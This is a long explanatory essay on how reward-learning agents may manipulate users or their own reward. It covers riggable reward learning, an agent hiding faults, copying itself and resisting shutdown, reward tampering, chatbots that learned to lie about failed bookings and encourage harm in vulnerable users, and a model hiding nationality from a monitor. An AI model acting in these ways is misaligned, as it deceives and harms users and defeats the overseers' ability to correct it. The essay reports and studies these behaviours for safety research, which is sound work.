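| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| The parents answer independently, and either answer is equally likely from each | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

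If the parents always agree, the right career is settled before the child asks, and either parent will reveal it. Learning is uninfluenceable when the world alone fixes the reward function, or at least the odds of each one. In symbols, for every reward function R,

P(R | history) = the sum, over all possible worlds, of P(R | world) × P(world | history)

The agent's actions can change what it knows about which world it is in. They can't change which reward function belongs to that world.

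A learning process is riggable if the agent's policy can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. Suppose a child will take up whichever career a parent names, and already knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. The child learns nothing by asking, but can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. Since banking pays ten times as much, the child has an incentive to ask the mother.

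If the parents are independent, the odds are 50:50 whichever one the child asks, so the child can't shift the outcome on average and the process is unriggable. But suppose that, unknown to the child, the mother favours banking and the father favours medicine. The right career would then be banking if the child asked the mother and medicine if the child asked the father. Nothing about the family determines which is correct, so the formula can't hold and the child's choice still influences the goal.

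The family could be the same in the riggable case, except that the child now knows what each parent will say. This matters for agents that keep learning. A new assistant may not know how its user will answer a question about their goals, but after a year it may be able to predict the answer to each way of asking. Knowing the user well makes the assistant more useful, but it also makes the user's answers easier to rig.

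An agent may even give up reward to change its goal. Suppose asking the mother takes 1 point off the child's reward, whichever career the child ends up with. A child already set on banking or medicine would do better by a point to ask the father. But the undecided child does best by asking the mother, which yields 10 − 1 = 9 points, while asking the father yields 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the process is unriggable, the best policy never makes this kind of sacrifice, which is certain to leave the agent worse off under every possible goal.

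### Reversing the goal

Unriggable learning can still lead to bad behavior. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess. The agent normally earns 1 point if its side wins, but before the toss it can swap the rewards so that it earns the point if the other side wins. With or without the swap, "white should win" and "black should win" each have a 50% chance of becoming the reward function. But the agent should always swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

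A fitness assistant could do something similar with its users. Suppose half of them want to run further and half want to sleep longer. The assistant could persuade the good runners to care about running and the good sleepers to care about sleep, so that every user ended up with a goal they had already met. If the two groups were equally large, half the users would still have each goal, and a developer who monitored only the totals would see nothing unusual.

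Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of possible worlds, that has the same average reward function after every history. The best behaviour is then the same in both. This is only partly reassuring, because the constructed process may contain rewards that nobody would choose. In one such construction for the independent parents, when both parents favour banking, the true reward is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

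The paper concludes that a learning process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". Silver and Sutton propose such a process. Preventing rigging, by the paper's remedy or another, requires deciding much more in advance, so they would lose some of the flexibility they want.

The conclusion covers whether an incentive exists, but not how large it is. If a parent answered "banker" 51% of the time in the morning and 49% in the evening, the process would be riggable, but choosing the better time to ask would gain the child only 0.18 points on average. The paper suggests looking for processes that are "almost unriggable" and easier to modify. An assistant that can choose its words, its timing and what it shows the user probably has much more influence than a child choosing when to ask.

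### How long influence takes to pay

Carroll and colleagues model a person whose reward function can change over time as a result of what an AI system does. In their example, Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points if it shows him one and gains 10 if it does nothing. But the first showing turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and the system gains 100 points for each later showing. If it then stops, it loses 100 points and Bob returns to his old views.

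Over H steps, the two policies earn:

influence: −100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

inaction: 10 × H

Influence earns 0 points over two steps and 100 over three, while inaction earns 20 and 30. Influence therefore earns more over any horizon longer than two steps. Over a year of daily steps, it earns 36,300 points, compared with 3,650 for inaction.

The penalty from Bob's first reaction would have to rise from 100 points to more than 32,750 to make inaction better over that year. Even if the change is that bad for Bob, a user with a thumbs-down button can't express an objection that large. Carroll and colleagues also consider letting Bob raise the penalty in anticipation of what he might become, but they argue that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and each would keep raising his numbers to outweigh the other's.

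A theorem in the paper extends the result beyond these particular numbers to simple cases with two reward functions, a predictable world and a change to the person that can't be reversed. If the system can get a higher average reward per step after changing the person than it ever could without doing so, influencing the person is the best policy whenever the horizon is long enough. This is because the continuing gain eventually outweighs any one-off loss of reward.

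What the system earns also depends on when Bob rates its steps. The table shows what the system would earn over three steps if Bob rated each step as it happened, if he rated all three at the end, or if the system used only his original preferences.

| Whose ratings count | Influence | Inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each step | 100 | 30 |
| Bob at the end | 300 | 30 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 30 |

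If Bob rates everything at the end, the agent avoids even the initial penalty, because by then Bob no longer objects. Influencing him would then increase the reward even of an agent that plans only one step ahead. This is a problem for grounded feedback, which comes after the consequences. Waiting helps users catch advice they come to regret, but it makes the problem harder to catch if the advice has changed what they regret.

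Using Bob's original preferences works here, but it can cause other problems. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy by those preferences would be to keep him one.

Shortening the horizon doesn't reliably remove the incentive to influence people either. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which increases a reader's engagement today but damages their trust later. A system that looks only one step ahead will serve clickbait, while one with a longer horizon will learn to avoid it. In another of their models, the benefit of influence fades with time, and influence is the best policy only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps, so a developer who tested that system at 5 and 16 steps would find no incentive.

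### When influence is welcome

Users want some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues describe a case with the same rewards as Bob's. Diana, who uses an AI personal trainer, is tired and scrolling on her couch. She doesn't want the trainer to nudge her into exercising, so it loses 100 points for the first nudge. After she has worked out, she has more energy and wants to be nudged, so it gains 100 points for each later nudge.

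Most people would probably approve of the trainer and object to what happened to Bob. The rewards don't distinguish the two cases, so an agent that learned only from them would treat both cases alike. A developer could add information about why the user changed their mind, or whether they would have agreed beforehand to being influenced, but someone would still have to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate. A rule against changing users' preferences at all would stop the trainer from doing its job.

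### Keeping the reward as it is

The simplest way for an agent to prevent a change to its reward is to avoid the feedback that would cause it. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' experiments, a simulated agent on a small grid could collect money, worth 10 points under a banker's reward function, or a stethoscope, worth 1 point under a doctor's. Each move subtracted 0.1 points. The agent could ask either of two parents which function to use, and both would say the doctor's. Until it asked, its reward was the average of the two functions. Taking the money without asking earned it 4.9 points, half of 10 minus 0.1 for one move. Asking would have committed it to the doctor's reward and left it with less than 1 point, so it learned not to ask. Under the doctor's reward, which its parents would have chosen, it scored −0.1 when it could have scored 0.9. A fitness assistant might similarly learn to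 skip a weekly check-in at which its user tends to ask for something harder.

An agent can also keep users from changing their preferences. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a cooking game in which a robot helps a person who likes carrying plates. Doing a task makes the person enjoy it more. A robot rewarded according to the person's original preferences has an incentive to stop them from putting even one onion in the pot, because they might come to like doing so and carry fewer plates. Collecting new feedback periodically may not help, since a person the agent has kept from changing may repeat the old preference.

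A more serious problem is that an agent may keep developers from intervening. Byrnes argues that switching off a faulty agent and editing its reward works only until the agent can foresee the correction. It can then plan around the correction, as someone packs a lunch when the cafeteria might be closed. The agent could hide the fault so that nobody thinks to switch it off, while gathering money and copying itself to other computers.

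An ordinary goal is enough to create this incentive. An agent asked to help a user learn Spanish over five years gets no reward from the final exam if it is switched off in the second year. Byrnes adds that money and extra copies of itself would also help the agent, whether it hired tutors or bribed whoever runs the exam.

The horizon again makes a large difference. Suppose an agent earns 10 points a day from a behaviour that its developers will stop after 30 days if they can see it, and the agent loses 1 point a day by hiding it. Over 30 days, the agent earns 300 points by acting openly and 270 by hiding the behaviour. Over a year, it still earns 300 by acting openly, but 3,285 by hiding the behaviour.

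Byrnes thinks there may be warnings first, such as agents that try to conceal something and fail. He expects developers to correct those agents in the usual way and believe they have solved the problem. The corrections would stop the attempts developers had noticed but give them little information about any they had missed.

An agent may change its future rewards to protect its current goals. Byrnes compares this to an alcoholic who wants to stop drinking and so takes disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant.

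His argument holds only if the agent has an aim that correction would frustrate, knows how its developers respond to faults, and plans well enough to get around those responses. It can't be used to predict how capable an agent would have to be. But the agents Silver and Sutton want to build would come closer to meeting these conditions than current agents do.

### Mistaking the signal for the goal

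Even a carefully chosen reward can leave an agent unsure what its goal is. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent that must infer its goal from what it observes. When people send it a large reward because they are satisfied with something in the world, the agent must work out what satisfied them. It may conclude instead that its goal is for the reward to be sent. No observation can refute this, because the agent receives a reward only when one has been sent.

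Suppose a fitness assistant earns reward when the user's watch reports a lower resting heart rate. The reward might be for improving the user's heart health or for lowering the number. Both explanations predict the same rewards as long as the watch works properly and stays on the user's wrist. If the assistant altered the number and still got the reward, that would be evidence against the heart-health explanation. If developers caught the change and withheld the reward, the assistant could conclude that it should have controlled the reward after the developers' check.

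On this argument, a sufficiently capable agent has an incentive to take over whatever delivers its reward and to stop anyone from regaining control of it. Grounding the reward in measurements doesn't remove the ambiguity, because a heart rate reaches the agent as a signal, just as a thumbs-up does. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

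This conclusion depends on strong assumptions. The agent must think of the unintended explanation, its design must not favour the intended one too heavily, and it must find it worthwhile to test which is right. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* describes two further assumptions. The first is that the agent's range of actions is wide enough to include some way of intervening, which fails for a simple system with restricted actions but could hold for an advanced one with internet access. The second is that an advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent at any game it is possible to win, including a contest with people over its reward.

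The assumption about how the agent interprets its reward seems the easiest to dispute. An agent built on a language model might lean strongly towards the intended interpretation from the start, because people write about health as a goal and heart rate as a way of measuring it. An agent trained without human data, like the one Silver's company plans, would not get that leaning from text.

### Whether trained agents would act on these incentives

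All these arguments describe what would earn the most reward, but a trained agent may not do that, and it may never reason about its reward at all. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses whether such systems really pursue reward. In many training methods, the training process uses the reward to adjust the policy, but the policy never receives the reward as an input. An agent could then become good at coaching without representing anything about how its developers score it.

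This reply assumes that further training won't produce an agent that works out the connection. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that people can easily see how tampering would raise an agent's reward, so there is no principled reason why an advanced learning system couldn't see this too. That makes tampering possible but not necessarily likely, since people can know how an addictive drug would feel and still refuse it. But an agent that plans with a value function already predicts its future reward, and after months with a user it would have a lot of evidence about what changes that reward.

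The reply also works better against Cohen and colleagues' argument than against Byrnes's. An agent that has no concept of reward but has learned to aim for a high step count still has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because that would mean fewer steps.

A second doubt is whether agents would have the means to do this. A chess program can't persuade anyone, and developers can keep an agent away from the computers that store its reward function. That second point assumes the restrictions will hold as agents become more capable. Byrnes objects that relying on them would pit people against increasingly competent and creative opponents. Restrictions are most useful against an agent that would edit its reward or copy itself elsewhere, and do much less to stop one from influencing its user. A fitness assistant, for example, needs no special access to suggest that eight hours' sleep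 matters more than a marathon.

An agent may learn to manipulate people even if it learns only habits and can't plan to do so. The agents in Armstrong and colleagues' grid experiments used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running estimate of the reward that will follow each action in each situation. They faced only 36 situations, which combined 12 squares with three possible states of the reward (banker, doctor or undecided). They had no explicit model of their parents and did no planning. Yet when the mother would say banker and the father doctor, they learned to visit the mother before collecting the money. The detour cut their score from a possible 9.9 to 9.5, but without it the banker's reward would never have become certain. The agent that avoided asking when both parents would say doctor was equally simple.

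An agent can influence people without aiming to. Carroll and colleagues say an agent has an incentive to influence someone whenever all of its best policies do so, even as an accidental side effect. For example, an assistant that sends cheerful messages because they earn good ratings might make its user less ambitious, even if it has no representation of ambition.

An agent can form a habit by trial and error only if it has had a chance to repeat the behavior. The grid agents could repeat the same short episode many times, and an assistant that asks about goals every week gets similar practice. But an agent trying to prevent its own shutdown may not get another attempt if it fails. It would have to succeed by planning or by learning from other agents' attempts, for example if a developer pooled the experience of 10,000 assistants and some of them had talked their users out of switching them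 off.

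## Experiments on systems that influence their users

Carroll and colleagues showed that an agent can earn more reward by changing a user like Bob, but it might never learn to do so in training. Researchers first tested whether it would by running ranking systems on simulated users, whom they could mislead without hurting anyone.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a recommender with Q-learning, the same simple method that taught the grid agents which parent to visit. The recommender consistently learned to polarise simulated users with its early suggestions, because later suggestions that matched the users' new views then succeeded more often.

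In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) scored recommendations to simulated users by both the users' current preferences and their original ones. A recommender that learned only to maximise engagement scored 7.49 by the current preferences and −0.08 by the original ones, so its success depended almost entirely on having changed its users. A version with a penalty for shifting preferences scored 5.28 by the current preferences and 6.21 by the original ones. The penalty lowered the engagement score by about 30%, so a company that tracked only engagement would have chosen the version that changed its users.

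In both studies, the researchers decided how recommendations would change the simulated users. The results show that a learning system will exploit malleable users, but they don't show how malleable real people are.

### Training a chatbot on simulated ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on chatbots. The test started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. After each round, the chatbot was trained on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. This continued until the ratings stopped rising.

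| Type of conversation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the user to act on it |
| Booking a trip | Not admitting that the booking tool had failed | Claim the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice, such as trying smoking | The user making that choice and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
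| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. The chatbot's replies varied at random, and training reinforced the ones that users liked, so Williams and colleagues did not have to show the chatbot how to behave harmfully.

Not every therapy user would realistically reward bad advice, so the researchers repeated that test with only 2% of users doing so. The background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the notes didn't say that anyone was gullible, so it must have used other clues.

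Harm of this kind is easy to miss. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a developer who reads 50 random conversations has more than a one in three chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. With the same share of vulnerable users, the trained chatbot also scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. One was to mix ordinary safety training into every round, which reduced the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour only a little, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer might have concluded that the problem was solved.

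The other safeguard was a second model, GPT-4o-mini, which judged conversations and removed harmful ones from the training data. This often helped, but no version worked reliably. In the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which the judge was less likely to catch. In the therapy conversations, the judge removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned from the remaining borderline ones to encourage harm.

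The chatbot's reasoning was not a reliable warning of harmful advice either. When the researchers had a trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

These experiments mostly show a chatbot exploiting weaknesses that users already had, rather than changing what users wanted. The conversations were also short. Williams and colleagues tried counting reward over up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the chatbot was not much more harmful than with one or two. The theoretical argument that influencing users earns more reward over longer horizons therefore remains largely untested in language models.

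The same harmful behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. No one appears to have repeated the experiment on the much more capable models of 2026. Those models may start with stronger safety training, but they are probably better at identifying which users are easy to please.

### What real users reward

Companies were already training chatbots on real users' reactions before Williams and colleagues ran their simulations. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at the chatbot company Chai that was trained on 50 million partial conversations to predict which replies would keep people engaged. The chatbot drafted several replies each time, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted score. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots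 encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback, including Chai. This pattern is only suggestive, since companion chatbots may also attract more vulnerable people.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled test at Meta, which trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to earn the heart reactions that users can leave on a chatbot's messages. Users leave a heart on about 0.1% of messages. In a live comparison with at least a million prompts for each version, the version with the strongest reward for hearts received 28% more hearts than the original, or about 13 per 10,000 messages if the original received 10.

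The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and when the researchers gave the reward for hearts too much weight, the model began repeating farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward also conflicted with safety, because users rarely leave hearts on refusals, even when refusing is right. Meta kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety to limit the damage, but both scores still fell somewhat. Han and colleagues measured how users reacted to the chatbot, but not whether it changed what they wanted.

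Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of training on ratings more closely in a smaller experiment, *PRISM-X*. They brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. One had been trained on that person's own ratings, another on everyone's combined ratings, and the other two on none of these ratings.

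People preferred the two models that had learned from ratings. On a ten-point scale, these models were half a point more sycophantic than the others and 0.63 points more inclined to act like a friend. People rated replies with either trait more highly, even after the researchers controlled for reply length. The effects are small compared with those in the simulations, but they come from real people and a single round of training.

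Learning from an individual's ratings added little. People chose the personalised model's first reply in 31.8% of trials and that of the model trained on pooled ratings in 28.5%. This is some evidence that models can't target individuals very precisely, at least when the model is small and has limited data on each person. An assistant that talked to someone every day for a year would have far more data to learn from.

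Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it picked the person's favourite model in 32.3% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. But it rewarded sycophancy about as much as real people did. Simulated users are therefore poor substitutes for particular individuals, but Williams and colleagues were probably right to assume that flattery earns good ratings. It is less clear how many real people would reward encouragement to take drugs.

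Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for replies that might harm users by distorting their beliefs, making moral judgements on their behalf or taking over their personal decisions. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average.

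Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying that the words weren't really theirs. If they had given a thumbs-up before sending the message, it would have rewarded the reply anyway. A model that Anthropic's researchers had trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness didn't reliably give such replies lower scores either. The study can't show that Claude caused users to approve, since people who want someone else to decide for them may both ask for these replies and like them. But it does show that real ratings can favour harmful influence, as they did when OpenAI added users' ratings to GPT-4o's reward.

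### Open and covert persuasion

An agent can profit from influencing its users only if it can influence them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems are more persuasive than skilled people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had paid time to prepare. In typed conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, they moved people's views on British policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

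AI also outperformed professional canvassers at raising money. People who had talked to a canvasser gave Save the Children about 7 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had chatted about something neutral, while those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, similarly found that leading models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did.

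All these systems argued openly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people covertly. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

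Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that require people to sit through an argument probably overstate the danger, since a chatbot can't force anyone to have that conversation.

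Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that the number of claims a chatbot can make partly explains the difference. Their AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the more claims a persuader made, the more people changed their minds, whether or not the claims were true. When the researchers limited an AI to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. A chatbot trying to influence users covertly can't make dozens of claims about a political issue when they asked about something else, because they would notice.

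The effects of open persuasion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. However, an assistant that talks to its user every day could keep renewing its influence.

These results are mixed evidence about agents whose reward depends on their users. AI systems can clearly persuade people, but slow, covert influence was weak in the one long trial. This makes it less likely that a general chatbot would gradually change its users' politics without their noticing. The trial is weaker evidence about a fitness assistant, whose user may discuss training goals with it daily and expects to hear its arguments. The assistant could give its advice openly and would need to hide only that following the advice would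 make its reward easier to earn. It also might only need to raise its satisfaction rating slightly, rather than change a political opinion.

An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If a chatbot changed the minds of half of the most persuadable 2% of users, and nobody else's, the average would move by 1 percentage point.

The chatbots in both studies followed researchers' instructions to persuade. Neither study trained a model on its own users' reactions, so neither shows whether an agent would learn to persuade people without being told to. To learn this by trial and error, an agent would need to detect which remarks worked. If about half of users would agree anyway, a standard statistical test needs roughly 90 people in each group to reliably detect a 21-percentage-point effect, but about 39,000 to detect a 1-point effect. A company that trained one model on millions of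 conversations could therefore reinforce even weakly persuasive remarks, while an assistant learning from a single user would probably need a much stronger effect.

Some researchers doubt that persuasive ability matters much outside experiments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that turning it into real-world influence may be harder than the experiments suggest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use these systems, yet there is no evidence of superhuman persuasion in the real world. This is a good reason to doubt predictions of sudden mass persuasion. It is weaker evidence about assistants that influence their own users, because that influence would appear in a company's data as rising satisfaction, and the company might conclude that its product had improved.

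### The missing experiment

Meta trained a model on its users' reactions, and Velez and colleagues followed users for eight weeks, but no published trial seems to have done both and checked whether the users had changed. Williams and colleagues considered testing with real users too costly, and possibly unethical for the harmful situations they studied. It would be safer to test a fitness assistant with adult volunteers who know that it may influence their goals and who choose only among harmless goals.

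Researchers could randomly assign the volunteers to four versions of the assistant for six months:

- a fixed model
- a model retrained each week on that week's ratings
- a model retrained to maximise ratings over the following months
- a model rewarded for measured steps and sleep, with users' feedback adjusting the weights, as Silver and Sutton propose

The second and third versions would show whether a longer horizon leads to more influence, and the fourth would test the proposal itself.

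Ratings could rise because the assistant improved or because its users became easier to please. Researchers could separate these effects by having volunteers rate the same recorded answers at the beginning and end of the experiment. Suppose that in the group with the learning model, the average rating rises from 6 to 8 for the live assistant and from 6 to 7 for the recorded answers, while both stay at 6 in the group with the fixed model. The recorded answers haven't changed, so about half of the rise in the live assistant's rating would come from a change in the users. Independent fitness tests could show whether the rest came from better coaching or another exploit.

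The researchers would also record everyone's goals at the start. People's goals change even without an assistant, so the group with the fixed model would show how much change to expect. At the end, volunteers would see their original goals and say whether they were glad to have changed them. They would answer again six months after they stopped using the assistant, when it could no longer influence the answer.

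Group averages wouldn't be enough, because if each group had 1,000 people and 2% of them were easy to exploit, that would be only about 20 people. The researchers would have to look for users whom the assistant treated differently from everyone else and read their conversations. They could also give copies of the trained assistant the same request from invented users who differed only in how dependent they seemed.

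Companies that already retrain models on user feedback could do much of this at little extra cost by adding the recorded answers and the questions about goals to the live comparisons they run before a release.

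## Designs meant to remove the incentive

An experiment like that could reveal that an assistant influences its users, but it wouldn't remove the assistant's incentive to do so. Researchers have proposed several ways of scoring an agent's actions so that it would get less reward, or none, for influencing people. Most of this work consists of proofs and very simple simulations, and each proposal gives up something that Silver and Sutton want.

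### Rewarding what users would have said

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable, and illustrate it with an envelope. If an agent's instructions are to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, the agent can't change its goal. If the instructions refer to the reward that will be in the envelope an hour from now, the agent can write its own. If they refer to the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing its own, because what it writes is not evidence of what that person would have written.

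A fitness assistant built this way would serve the goals its user would have reported if the assistant had stayed silent. Talking the user out of a marathon wouldn't change those goals, so it wouldn't change the reward.

The researchers tested the idea in their small grid, where an agent can ask its mother or father whether to collect a banker's money or a doctor's stethoscope. The counterfactual agent's reward was whatever the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her. They also treated her answer as correct when scoring both agents.

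| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own count | Standard agent, by the correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers, each equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the third case, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer, and he disagrees with the mother half the time. The counterfactual agent walks further to ask the mother.

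The scoring was bound to favour the counterfactual agent, because the researchers judged correctness by the same target the agent was trained on. The experiment still shows that a simple learning algorithm can learn from such a reward, and that the pointless questions and the refusal to ask then disappear. But these agents had the probability of each answer. A real assistant would have to estimate what its user would have said after a year without it. Nobody can measure that, so the reward would not be grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense. A developer could track similar people who had no assistant, but their answers would give only an average.

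The method can also block the corrections that matter most. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* notes that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real update if the user would not have made it in the imagined world. Suppose the user injures a knee following the assistant's running plan and asks it to put rest first. In the imagined world without the assistant, the user would not have been injured or made the request. Unless the imagined reward already counted knee pain, the assistant has no reason to comply. A counterfactual agent may also have an incentive to learn the user's goals faster than the user would like, such as by interrogating them.

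### Judging plans by the present reward

Another approach is to have the agent score every plan with its current reward function. The agent would then gain nothing by changing the function to give higher rewards later, because it would score that plan with the current function too. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a version of this approach in 2007.

How such an agent responds to correction depends on whether it takes into account that a new reward function would change its later behaviour. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that should gather diamonds but has a reward function that mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also go to a place where it can alter the function itself.

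An ordinary agent does best by changing its reward function so that both rocks and diamonds are rewarded, then collecting both. An agent that judges plans by its current reward function, and foresees what a correction would do, avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. If it instead plans as if its current reward function will never change, it has no reason to avoid the user or tamper with the function, and it gathers diamonds after the user corrects it.

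This indifference would suit Silver and Sutton's proposal much better than resistance, but it is a weak form of cooperation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) cites a 2015 definition by Nate Soares and colleagues, under which a correctable agent should also tend to repair safety measures that break. An indifferent fitness assistant would have no reason to mention that its feedback button had stopped working. It also wouldn't allow for the user changing their mind. If today's reward counted only steps, it might persuade the user to sell their bicycle, even if they might later want cycling to count.

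The learning algorithm may affect which kind of agent developers get. The reward-tampering paper suggests that Q-learning may naturally produce indifferent agents, while SARSA, a related method that accounts for how the agent will really behave later, may produce agents that protect their reward. But Q-learning alone isn't enough. Armstrong and colleagues' grid agents used it and still manipulated their reward, because their score came from the reward function they ended up with.

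Scoring plans by the present reward function also doesn't prevent faked measurements. If that function counts steps, a tracker attached to a paint shaker still earns points. One remedy, which the paper credits to Bill Hibbard, is to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its sensors. An assistant that knew the tracker was on a shaker would then earn nothing for the false steps. But the reward function would have to interpret those beliefs correctly, which is hard when they are patterns of activity inside a large neural network.

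### Short horizons and MONA

If agents benefit from influence because they plan ahead, developers could stop training them to plan ahead, but a short-sighted agent is not very useful. The Google DeepMind paper *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Training scores each step on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. What actually happens later does not affect the score, so an agent gains nothing by setting up a future exploit unless the overseer thinks the setup itself is a good idea.

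The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which bad code could pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower on the measured reward, but its code did better on thorough tests that the researchers had held back.

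In the second environment, the same model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. The summary for a Welsh applicant who earned $355 a year more than she spent included praise for her "very low debt-to-income ratio", while the summary for an otherwise identical English applicant included a warning about very little disposable income. A monitor for mentions of nationality almost never caught this. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality made almost no difference to its results.

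The third environment was a grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera and push in a second box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports rates from the original project's data for a version with a neural network. The ordinarily trained agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

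These are good demonstrations that MONA removes exploits in which one step prepares for another. The language-model tasks had only two steps, so they provide little evidence about agents that work for months. MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't prevent flattery, and under their theorem the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action. If a fitness assistant's user were also its overseer, the assistant would have no training incentive to spend weeks wearing down the user's interest in a marathon, but it could still learn which remarks win immediate approval.

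In MONA, the overseer has to judge whether a plan seems good without seeing how it turned out. In a further loan experiment, the researchers instead had a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used its result as the approval, and the model being trained soon learned to hide nationality in its summaries again. Silver and Sutton would object most to the overseer's judgement, because it is the human prejudgement they want to replace. Byrnes observes that MONA avoids long plans that people don't understand, while Silver and Sutton want agents to discover them.

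Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback. They write that a system trained with MONA would find it difficult, perhaps impossible, to discover something like AlphaGo's move 37. For the systems of early 2025, they recommended better monitoring instead of MONA. They expect MONA to become useful once agents can hide their exploits from monitors or prevent people from correcting them.

Developers could choose a horizon between one step and the whole task. In the camera grid, a longer horizon tended to improve performance but also made cheating more likely. Each step also has to be too short for the agent to do unacceptable damage, and for a very capable agent that might be very short.

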